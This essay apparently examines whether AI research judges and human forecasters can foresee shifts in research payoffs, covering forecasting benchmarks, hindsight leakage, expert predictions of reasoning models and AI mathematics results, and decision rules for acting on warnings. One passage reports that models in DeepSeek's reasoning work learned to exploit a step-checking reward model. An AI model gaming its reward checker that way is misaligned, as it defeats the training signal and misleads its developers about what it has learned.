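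A judge that relies so much on past results could be badly misled when those results stop applying, as one small case shows. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, had improved most of the systems in the records, but another system, Nanochat, already used it. A simple statistical method that averages the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve Nanochat by 0.018 on the error measure, but the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without the records, predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035.

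Claude Opus 5 still ranked changes to Nanochat better with records from the other systems than without them (0.71 against 0.57), while the simple method's ranking was slightly worse than random. A language model can therefore discount old results when it is given the reason they no longer apply. Here the description of Nanochat included that reason, but before a real shift somebody has to find it first.

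### Predicting where research will go

Four benchmarks from 2026 set more open-ended tasks than choosing between two ideas. For *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 tasks and supplied only papers from before each task's cutoff in late 2025. In a quarter of the tasks, a system has to choose which of several research directions will gain momentum. In the rest, it has to find a bottleneck, rank plans for a research team, or choose a suitable conference for a project.

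Agents that search the papers and reason in several steps hardly improved the forecasts. GPT-5.2 scored 0.619 by itself and 0.636 to 0.648 as part of an agent, on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with later developments. However, a model that Tian and colleagues had trained to imitate human ratings gave the agents' answers higher scores for persuasiveness.

In one task, an agent gave its lowest ranking to work on evaluating embodied AI, such as robots, because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked the same work first because the same immaturity made evaluation the bottleneck. The agent's answer scored 0.892 for use of evidence but only 0.200 for agreement with later developments. Adding a check between the evidence and the decision raised agreement by only 0.028 on average.

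In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems could identify the early signs of topics that later became important. They named a topic that was mature by 2024, such as large language models, and asked for at least ten problems or methods that had been obscure forerunners of it. The reference list contains 66 forerunners that started out rare, grew by 2023 and grew again in 2024. The best system scored 10.1 percent on F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

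This score understates how well the systems did. Most topics had only one or two reference answers of each kind, so a system that listed ten answers and found every reference answer would average only about 33 percent. One annotator judged 57 percent of a sample of unmatched answers plausible, and another judged 49 percent plausible. Recall is a fairer measure, but the best system's ten most confident answers still included only 18.5 percent of the reference answers. The systems also had a great deal of help, since knowing in 2019 that large language models would become important would have been most of the forecast.

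In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues introduce IdeaForecastBench. A model proposes five ideas for each of 52 machine learning topics at each of 12 monthly cutoffs, and another model checks whether papers from roughly the next three months match them. When GPT-4.1 worked from a summary of recent papers, it had at least one match in 76 percent of cases. The older Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters, had at least one match in 95 percent.

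Much of this lead may come from the vagueness of Qwen2.5's ideas. A model that rated the ideas without seeing the later papers found Qwen2.5's much broader. Across all the rated ideas, 41 percent of the broadest matched a later paper, compared with 21 percent of the most specific. Each topic had about 313 new papers on average, so a broad idea had many chances to match one. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the lead breadth explained.

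*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure to train models. A model writes a proposal from a research question and some earlier papers, and the proposal is scored by how closely it matches the most similar 2025 paper. Training on papers from 2024 raised a Qwen2.5 model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. But each test question came from a real 2025 paper. Before this training, the model scored 62.6 from the question alone and only 51.3 from the earlier papers alone, so much of the apparent foresight came from being given a question that someone would soon ask.

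All four benchmarks reward popularity to some degree.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Does following the crowd help? |
|---|---|---|
| ForeSci, direction tasks | Choosing the direction that gained momentum, or one of about four acceptable neighbours | Yes, if current trends continue |
| BackTrend | Naming something that was rare at first and more common by 2024 | Less, because it must not have been popular early on |
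| IdeaForecastBench | Proposing an idea that matches a paper from the next few months | Yes, because small continuations of current work count |
| Future-aligned proposals | Resembling at least one paper from the following year | Mostly, though a single unusual paper is enough |

None of them measures research payoff. Wang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream and incremental work and say they do not know whether the approach extends to disruptive shifts.

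### Hindsight in the training data

Limiting which papers a model can look up does not remove what it learned in training. Researchers often just tell the model to ignore knowledge from after a chosen date. One such instruction, reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tells the model that its memory ends on that date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. The model that labelled abstracts for Ustyuzhanin and colleagues had similar instructions, but later knowledge could still have influenced its judgements without showing in its answers.

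Checking the answers for leaks has the same limitation. Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers for names that appeared only after the cutoff, and none of the 117 candidates they found was a real leak. This rules out obvious leaks, but later training data could still have influenced an answer without being mentioned in it. Their better safeguard was to use only models whose stated knowledge cutoffs came before the end of September 2025.

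Researchers can also compare a model's performance on papers from before and after its training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) does this for AI agents that conduct scientific investigations, and concludes that they do worse on problems that are new to them. But performance may also drop because the later problems are harder.

The strongest protection against leaks of later knowledge is to train a model from scratch on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English texts from before 1930. Its makers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models of this kind with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, where correct answers about events after a model's cutoff suggest a leak.

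The most useful models for research are in *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026). Gebhart and Funk trained a separate model for every cutoff year from 2013 to 2025 on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages. Each model has its own vocabulary, because one drawn from later text would include, as single units, terms that became common only after the cutoff. A second set of models is also trained on citations that existed by the cutoff. SciTBERT models turn a text into a list of numbers and don't answer questions, so a researcher would have to train a small additional model to judge research from those numbers.

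Gebhart and Funk date patent texts by application year, but American applications usually become public about 18 months after filing. The 2016 model may therefore contain text that outsiders could not read until 2018.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses old models in another way. It measures how improbable the wording of an abstract is under a model whose training ended before the abstract was written, and treats high improbability as a sign of important work. The method needs the abstract, so at best it detects such work early, and it may miss a new technique or dataset described in ordinary words.

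### A test across the Transformer shift

With SciTBERT, researchers could test a judge across the move to Transformers. The change that followed AlexNet is out of reach because it began before the earliest cutoff. A fair test would need these rules:

1. **Fix the cutoffs.** Build one judge on each of the 2016, 2017 and 2018 models, and train it only on pairs whose results were public by the end of that year.
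2. **Use the original wording.** Take the descriptions from the first version of each paper and delete the results. A modern model that summarised them might emphasise details that only later proved important.
3. **Choose pairs by a rule.** Include every pair of methods that papers from 2019 compared on the same benchmarks, so that nobody can pick the contests that made the shift famous.
4. **Score each idea separately.** The order of the two ideas then cannot matter, and guessing gives 50 percent.
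5. **Separate the kinds of comparison.** Report contests within a research direction apart from those between directions, and add a field that had no shift in those years.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Pairs from 2019 | 2016 cutoff | 2017 cutoff | 2018 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field without a shift | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Recurrent against recurrent | 66% | 69% | 71% |
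| Recurrent against Transformer | 30% | 52% | 74% |

The first row shows accuracy falling by about two points a year, which is ordinary ageing. In the last row, the 2016 judge's 30 percent is far worse than guessing, so it is applying a rule that no longer holds. Its accuracy recovers only once its training data include results from after the shift, which means the judge has detected the shift rather than foreseen it. If the 2016 judge scored 70 percent instead, it would have predicted the Transformer's advantage from a description alone. Overall accuracy would hide most of this failure. If pairs comparing recurrent networks with Transformers made up a tenth of the total and the 2016 judge got 67 percent of the rest right, its overall accuracy would still be about 63 percent.

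A second judge with the 2016 cutoff could also receive information from that year about the break, such as chip announcements and the results of small attention-only systems. Any improvement over the first judge would show how much that information helped. The same pairs could also be given to a current model told to ignore everything after 2016. The difference in scores would indicate how much hindsight could inflate the results, although part of it would come from the current model's greater ability.

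This would still only test whether a judge recognises a winning design from its description. To test whether the shift itself could be foreseen, researchers would need a model that can answer questions, like Talkie, but with training data that ends in 2016. For every widely used component, not just recurrence, they could ask it how likely a system without that component was to hold the record on each benchmark two years later.

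The biggest obstacle is the small number of shifts. Thousands of pairs from 2019 may all depend on whether Transformers became dominant, in which case they amount to little more than one trial. Researchers would need to apply the same rules to many fields and years, including cases such as capsule networks, where a promising design did not become dominant. Even with five independent shifts, a judge that guessed the direction of each at random would get at least four right 19 percent of the time.

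Li and colleagues recommend freezing forecasts before the papers that will test them appear, as Gracia did with the sealed bets. A laboratory that already uses a research judge could do this with little extra work by keeping dated copies of the judge and its rankings, including the projects it turned down. After a shift in payoffs, the laboratory could check what the judge had predicted, but it would also need results for some of the rejected projects.

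## Did experts foresee reasoning models and the AI mathematics results of 2026?

Human experts have made dated forecasts that can be checked against two recent shifts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that works on a question at length before answering and does better the longer it works. Two years later, AI systems solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics within a few months. Several forecasters correctly predicted the direction of these changes, but most expected them to come later.

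### From a board game to o1

A language model uses computing power during training and again whenever it answers a question, when it is called *test-time compute*. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far one can replace the other by training about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. AlphaZero is a program that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. With ten times as much training, it could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

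Using more compute per move can also make up for less training. Suppose training takes 1,000,000 units of compute and each move takes 1. Cutting the training to 100,000 units saves 900,000, but each move then takes about 15. The lightly trained program uses less compute in total for roughly the first 64,000 moves. Less training therefore suits someone with a few very hard questions better than a company that answers millions of easy ones.

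The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same gain in strength to take much less compute at test time than in training. A possible explanation is that search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play in every position. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to part of Jones's data and extrapolated it accurately to longer searches. But Jones warned that the smooth relation between compute and strength might be peculiar to Hex. Games also have fixed rules and a clear winner, which most questions put to a language model lack.

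The simplest way for a language model to use more test-time compute was to write many answers and pick the best. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two kinds of automatic checker on mathematics problems, with up to 500 attempts per problem. A checker trained on the correctness of each step chose right answers clearly more often than one trained only on outcomes. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review published that December, nine months before o1, listed step checking among the gains available to existing models and put its advantage at about 8 percent.

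The closest public precursor was *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024). It found that a language model given extra test-time compute on competition mathematics could outperform a model 14 times larger on problems the smaller model already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, the extra compute hardly helped, and more pretraining worked better. The paper also described most earlier findings on such methods as negative, so someone who read the whole literature had good reasons to doubt the approach.

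OpenAI released o1 about a month later. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the model's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

### What people inside OpenAI knew

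OpenAI had been working toward reasoning models for years. In 2022, Lightman joined a team called MathGen that taught models to solve high school competition problems, according to Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. After advances in 2023, the company set up another team under Daniel Selsam, whose work contributed to o1, according to another version of the article at All Global News.

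Some of this leaked in November 2023, when Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) brought the story to a wider public. The system could do only grade-school mathematics, but a source told Reuters that this had made researchers very optimistic (quoted by OODA Loop). Reuters could not verify the system's abilities. The Decoder added that, according to a source who spoke to The Verge, the board never received the letter in which staff supposedly warned it.

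Outsiders had only a disputed rumour about a model that could do primary-school maths. The researchers' optimism was more informative because, unlike outsiders, they could see how quickly the results were improving. But laboratory staff are often optimistic about their own projects, and nobody has counted the rumoured breakthroughs that came to nothing.

A second leak concerned the project's method. According to Digital Trends, Reuters reported that the project, by then code-named Strawberry, resembled a 2022 Stanford technique in which a model generates its own training data. Metz (2024) confirmed the day o1 was released that it was Strawberry.

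| Date | Public signal | Lead over o1's release | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Jones's trade-off in Hex | 41 months | Whether it holds for language |
| May 2023 | Step checking | 16 months | Whether a model can reason better, and not only choose among its attempts |
| November 2023 | Reports about Q* | Almost 10 months | What the method was, and whether the reports were true |
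| August 2024 | Snell and colleagues | About a month | Whether hard questions would ever benefit |

These lead times overstate how early the later signals came, because the shift had begun inside OpenAI before the public saw it. *o1* (2024), an independent fact sheet, estimates that the model trained from February to June 2024. If so, someone who changed plans after reading Snell and colleagues in August acted before the release but after the model had been trained. Castle and colleagues' third condition, that the forecaster has the information when the forecast is made, held for only a few dozen people.

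Competing laboratories could at least guess the direction of research. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail for many leading AI labs". Even after o1's release, outsiders were unsure whether it was a new paradigm. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, raised that question and found that o1 scored only modestly.

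A laboratory that understood the earlier work correctly could still have chosen the wrong method. The obvious ways to build on that work were step checking and tree search, in which a program explores many continuations before choosing one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried both for its reasoning model without success. Models learned to exploit the step checker, and Snell and colleagues had already found that a checker trained on the public step-checking data was easy to fool. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game.

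DeepSeek succeeded with rewards based on outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) cites this as one reason to think that step-by-step feedback has a less fundamental advantage than researchers had believed. A forecaster who expected in 2023 that models would gain from longer reasoning was right, but a laboratory that spent its budget on labelling steps would have gained less than it hoped.

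### An Olympiad gold medal ahead of schedule

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score because some of them included probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts in AI and other fields and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question asked in which year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. This happened in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent probability and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

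Both groups also underestimated the scores language models would reach on three other benchmarks. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Errors in the same direction are typical of a location shift. But these four are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because faster progress in language models would have raised all four results together.

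The Olympiad forecasts got the date wrong. Someone who expected gold in 2030 would have given 2025 a low probability and still had the direction right. Such a forecast would have been quite useful to a funder deciding in 2022 what to support for the next ten years, but a doctoral student with a four-year project would have needed an accurate date.

Later forecasts came much closer. The question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in August 2024, about six weeks before o1's release. The median answer was December 2025, though only 21 people had answered. Those who answered after o1's release were following a shift that had already begun.

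The gold medal models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not publicly available, so Manifold's market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no. A trader who correctly judged what AI could do could still lose the bet because the public had no access to the models. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, remarked that developers must be estimating their own chances, which outsiders could only guess at.

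Wei, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that the team made "a mad dash" for the Olympiad, starting only a few months beforehand. Private knowledge seems to have given OpenAI years of lead time on the general direction but only months on the Olympiad result.

### From contest problems to open ones

Like contest problems, the extremely difficult problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath set have known solutions, and a computer can check the answers. In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The record was 2 percent when the survey opened and 24 percent after OpenAI presented o3. The median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's analysis.

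Signs that AI could also solve *open* problems were harder to interpret. Many of them came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the questions of Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. Dahlgren (2026), in *AI for mathematics*, reports that by late March 2026 AI tools had helped to solve around 50 of these, and that AI had also solved one of the unsolved problems that Epoch AI had added to FrontierMath. The figure of 50 is less impressive given that 111 problems on the list had changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because someone found a forgotten solution (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Many of the questions were obscure, so solving one was not necessarily difficult.

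Then the results became much harder to dismiss:

- By July 2026, AI systems had made what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls significant autonomous contributions to research, with the unit distance problem, a famous question by Erdős about points in the plane, as its example.
- On July 30 came a disproof of a 153-year-old conjecture by James Clerk Maxwell, and on August 1 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, a sequence traced by The Algorithmic Bridge.
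- On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems.
- On November 20 the Riemann hypothesis fell to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with internal versions of Claude.

The October release is the most informative for a forecaster because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Of these, 372, or 9 percent, led to a paper. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions to false claims.

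djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

### Who expected this?

On the day o1 came out, Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind it, wrote that OpenAI wanted future versions to think for days or even weeks, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A competitor produced the proof 26 months later. Brown had identified the mechanism and the direction, but he gave no date or probability, and he mentioned the proof alongside a cancer drug and better batteries.

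OpenAI's own researchers did not sound confident about the next step after the Olympiad success. The summary of Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, in which Brown took part, states that "a large gap" remained between the contest and real research breakthroughs. That may well have been accurate then, but it was a poor guide to timing, since OpenAI published its ten results about a year later.

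In December 2025, AGI Friday's newsletter post *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* made a more explicit forecast. A human team had posed an open problem to GPT-5.2 and checked its solution. The post took this as a sign that the rest of math was a matter of time, though it allowed that progress might stall. The big October release came ten months later. "All of math" was too strong, because nine in ten of the problems OpenAI tried went unsolved, but the forecast was right about direction and roughly right about timing. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* made the more modest forecast that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. It drew partly on the Erdős results, though it noted that their significance was hard to judge.

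Others expected less from similar evidence. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, excellent on some problems and poor on others. The October success rate fits that description, as do the results on the Riemann hypothesis and many lesser unsolved problems. But AI with jagged abilities can still change a field if it does well enough on some problems.

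Failed attempts were an especially misleading guide. In August 2026, Brown mentioned that OpenAI had also tried the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without success. Understanding AI repeated this in a reply to a reader, guessed that at most 1 to 5 percent of the attempted conjectures had been resolved, and noted that AI had solved only 3 of Epoch AI's 50 open problems. These points were sensible, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved less than four months later. Willison (2026) had also asked in August how many attempts OpenAI had made to get its ten successes, a number the company had not disclosed. Without it, outsiders could not tell whether the successes reflected a high success rate or an unusually lucky selection, and they could not test the model because OpenAI had not released it.

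Specialists were no better prepared. The October papers, released a month and a half before the Riemann proof, included a weaker version of the hypothesis, which excludes zeros of the zeta function from part of the region where they might lie. Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Later events supported what Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) two weeks before the October release, that no mathematician could predict where the field would be in even three months.

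### The same forecasters' other forecasts

So many people were commenting on AI that some were bound to be right about mathematics. Their other forecasts help show whether they had a method that works.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
| The same | Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 |
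| The same | Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million |
| 2025 survey | FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same | Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| The same | Combined revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| The same | Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The tournament's participants were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology, so adjusting all their forecasts toward faster progress would have improved some and made others worse. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both climate questions, for which they predicted a hydrogen price of $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes of captured carbon dioxide.

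Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would have missed the Olympiad gold, so its good average record isn't evidence of foresight.

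Extending trends worked better for AI benchmarks, but not for AI revenue. Epoch AI attributes the Cybench miss partly to forecasters ignoring the existing trend. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, but the trend shifted and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion.

People on prediction markets also drew on recent failures. Before the 2026 Olympiad, Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 62 percent, after staying between 60 and 70 percent for about a year. One commenter cited First Proof, a recent test in which AI had solved only two of ten research problems by itself, as a reason for doubt. The test showed a real weakness but was a poor guide to the rest of the year, when AI solved hundreds of open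 problems.

Most of these errors concerned date or size. Errors of direction were rarer and more specific. Snell and colleagues' results gave reason to expect, wrongly, that longer thinking would help least on the hardest problems. Most experts also expected the wrong answer to a question Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, which was whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently with help from a suitable classical function. They expected the answer to be no, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's model proved it is yes. Someone who had correctly forecast when AI would succeed could therefore still have been trying to prove the wrong statement.

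### What an open problem is worth now

Choosing a well-known open problem used to be risky for a mathematician mainly because the problem was hard, since it would almost certainly still be open in two years. By djbinder's count, fewer than one of the top 100 problems was solved per year between 1992 and 2025, so each had about a 98 percent chance of staying open for another two years. When 32 are solved in six months, 68 percent remain. If the same share of the remaining problems were solved every six months, 0.68⁴, or 21 percent, would remain after two years.

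Suppose a doctoral student needs two years for such a problem and would have a one in four chance of solving it. The chance of solving it before anyone else was about 25 percent at the old pace and is about 5 percent at the new one. The calculation is rough, because the easier problems were probably solved first, while the models keep improving. A problem that AI has tried many times and failed to solve may be safer from competition, but it may also be too hard for the student.

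The payoff has moved the other way for someone who lets a model do the work. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes, with some irony, a procedure in which someone finds a problem that a respected mathematician has written down, pastes it into a model, adds a few words of encouragement and waits an hour or two. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the successful attempt behind each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Each result took about 11 attempts, so if the failed ones cost as much as the successful one, the total was $1,100 to $11,000 per result, less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

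Publishing a list of problems used to attract people to a field, but Anderson now compares it to painting a target on the field. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, warned in September that good open problems were being used up faster than they could be replaced. Anyone can write down new problems, but most would teach nobody anything, such as finding some very distant digit of pi. In a passage quoted by Willison, Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions secret. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to a Caltech event with $2 million in AI credits for solving open problems, and complains of harm to people who are close to proving the same results.

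Tao's warning came four weeks before the October release, but after the July and August results. In it, he correctly predicted how far the change would go, but not that it would begin.

Work on new tools may have kept more of its payoff than work on known problems. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, had developed an unusual technique with a colleague and later found it in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Explaining the new proofs may not be a safe choice, even though hardly anyone understood them when they appeared, because AI can help with that too. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the solved problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, and found the proof nearly unreadable. When she wanted to know what one of its central constructions achieved, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which pieced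 the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

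## When is a warning worth acting on, and does acting on it change the outcome?

A mathematician who suspected in early 2026 that AI would soon solve well-known open problems still had to decide whether to change plans. Changing direction is expensive, and the warning might have been false. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, take a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10 percent. For a shift in research payoffs, the rule is to switch if

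probability of the shift > cost of switching / gain if the shift is real.

### A warning that is right 27 percent of the time

In an invented example, a laboratory receives a warning that a new research direction is about to overtake its own. The warning has a 27 percent chance of being right, which was the precision of Khanbayov and Kurban's topic screen. Switching costs 40. If the shift is real, the laboratory gets back 100 by switching early or 60 by switching after it detects the shift. If the warning is false, it gets back nothing by switching.

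The rule sets the threshold at 40/100, or 40 percent, so the laboratory should not switch at once. It could instead wait until it detects the shift, or pay 5 for a small test that shows whether the shift will happen, early enough to switch ahead of it.

| Choice | Average value at 27% | At 13.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at once | 0.27 × 100 − 40 = −13 | −26.5 |
| Wait for detection, then switch | 0.27 × (60 − 40) = 5.4 | 2.7 |
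| Test, then switch if the shift is real | 0.27 × (100 − 40) − 5 = 11.2 | 3.1 |

The last column uses the base rate from the same study, so it applies to a topic the laboratory has had no warning about. Testing is the best choice in both columns, but it beats waiting by only 0.4 for an average topic, compared with 5.8 for a flagged one. A laboratory that can run only a few tests should therefore use them on flagged topics, even though most of those warnings are false. With these costs, testing is the best choice for any probability between 12.5 and 87.5 percent.

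The ranking depends heavily on the test being perfect. If the test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the shift is real, the test's value at 27 percent drops from 11.2 to 3.2, which is less than the value of waiting. Most of that drop comes from false alarms that pass the test and lead to a wasted switch. To be worth more than waiting, the test has to be right about 86 percent of the time for a flagged topic and 99 percent for an average one. Small experiments in machine learning may be less accurate than this, because some methods look worse than the alternatives at small scale and do better only at large scale.

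The ranking also depends on how much the laboratory loses by waiting. If it could detect the shift quickly enough to get back 90 instead of 60, waiting would be worth 13.5 and would be better than testing. If it would get back 40 or less, a late switch would not cover its cost. If the test is slow enough to reduce the early return from 100 to below about 79, the laboratory does no better by testing than by waiting.

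The 27 percent figure is probably also too high, because the screen predicted surges in papers rather than payoffs. If only half of those surges brought higher payoffs, the chance would fall back to about 13.5 percent, and testing would be hardly better than waiting.

These values are averages over many decisions, but a small laboratory might not survive one missed shift. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) examines this problem for weather hazards. In its example, the event happens one time in 30, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when false alarms occur on 8 percent of the days without an event. For someone who mainly wants to avoid a very large total loss, the best rate is 23 percent.

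People stop heeding a source that is often wrong, so anyone who issues warnings to others may need a stricter threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) assumed that compliance falls as false alarms rise, and found that the best probability threshold for a public warning can then be higher than the ratio of cost to loss. A funder that announces coming shifts to a whole field should therefore probably demand better evidence than a laboratory deciding for itself.

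### Adapting quickly instead

Econometricians have good evidence that forecasters can do well without foresight. In the simulated location shift described earlier, forecasters who kept using the old model had a typical error of 4.1. Those who added their latest error to the next forecast reduced this to about 1.5 one period after the break. Even perfect knowledge of the shift would have left an error of about 1, because of the noise. Castle and colleagues found that knowing the date and form of a gradual shift brought little advantage for up to four periods.

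Correcting a forecast by its latest error can make it worse, because that error contains noise as well as the shift. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error after correction is √2, or about 1.4, whatever the size of the shift. Without correction, the typical error for a shift of size s is √(s² + 1). Correction is therefore much better for a shift of 4, where the uncorrected error is about 4.1, but slightly worse for a shift of 0.8, where the uncorrected error is about 1.3.

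Forecasters may not need a warning to adapt to a change. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tested a method that checks for breaks and, after finding one, gradually moves to a model fitted only to newer data. In simulations and on many British and American economic series, it improved forecasts only slightly. They preferred methods that always give recent data more weight, such as averaging forecasts based on longer and shorter stretches of history. This averaging worked best in some cases and lost little accuracy when no break occurred. By analogy, a laboratory could regularly refit its research judge with extra weight on recent results.

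A forecaster can easily replace last month's forecast, but a laboratory can't replace specialised computers, newly hired experts or a half-finished training run as easily. People are also expensive to redirect. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates, using data from the US National Institutes of Health, that getting a scientist to move even to slightly different topics takes substantial funding. However, such grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds that research tends to have less impact the further researchers move from their earlier work. This penalty appears across fields and career stages, and it has been growing.

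Foresight is therefore most valuable just before a commitment. Suppose the laboratory in the example is about to buy computers, and a type specialised for its current method would raise the cost of a later switch from 40 to 70. Switching after detection would no longer be worthwhile, since it returns only 60. Testing and switching early would still be worthwhile, but its average value would fall by 8.1 (0.27 × 30). The laboratory should therefore be willing to pay up to 8.1 more for flexible computers, even though the same warning is far too weak to justify switching now.

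### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far we have assumed that the chance of a shift is the same whatever anyone does about it. But if many people trust a forecast, their response can change the result. Castle and colleagues give the example of a driver who has the car's brakes repaired, soon afterwards makes a successful emergency stop, and does not complain to the garage that no accident happened. If a forecaster warns that a research method is running out of easy gains and half its users leave, those who stay may find enough left to do, and the warning will then look mistaken.

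Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes this as the model's use changing the distribution of the data. A widely used research judge could therefore cause a structural break itself.

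Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe two research directions, A and B. Suppose that without a forecast, 60 percent of projects in A and 40 percent of those in B would succeed. A published forecast draws talent and money to the direction it favours. Each percentage point above 50 in the forecast for A raises A's success rate by 0.2 percentage points and lowers B's by the same amount.

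The forecaster first announces 60 percent for A, and 62 percent of the projects succeed. The next year the forecaster announces 62 percent, and 62.4 percent succeed. The forecast and the result both settle at 62.5 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*, because retraining on the results it produces would not change it.

A stable forecast does not necessarily get the best score. The score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and each project's outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

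| Forecast for A | Actual success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

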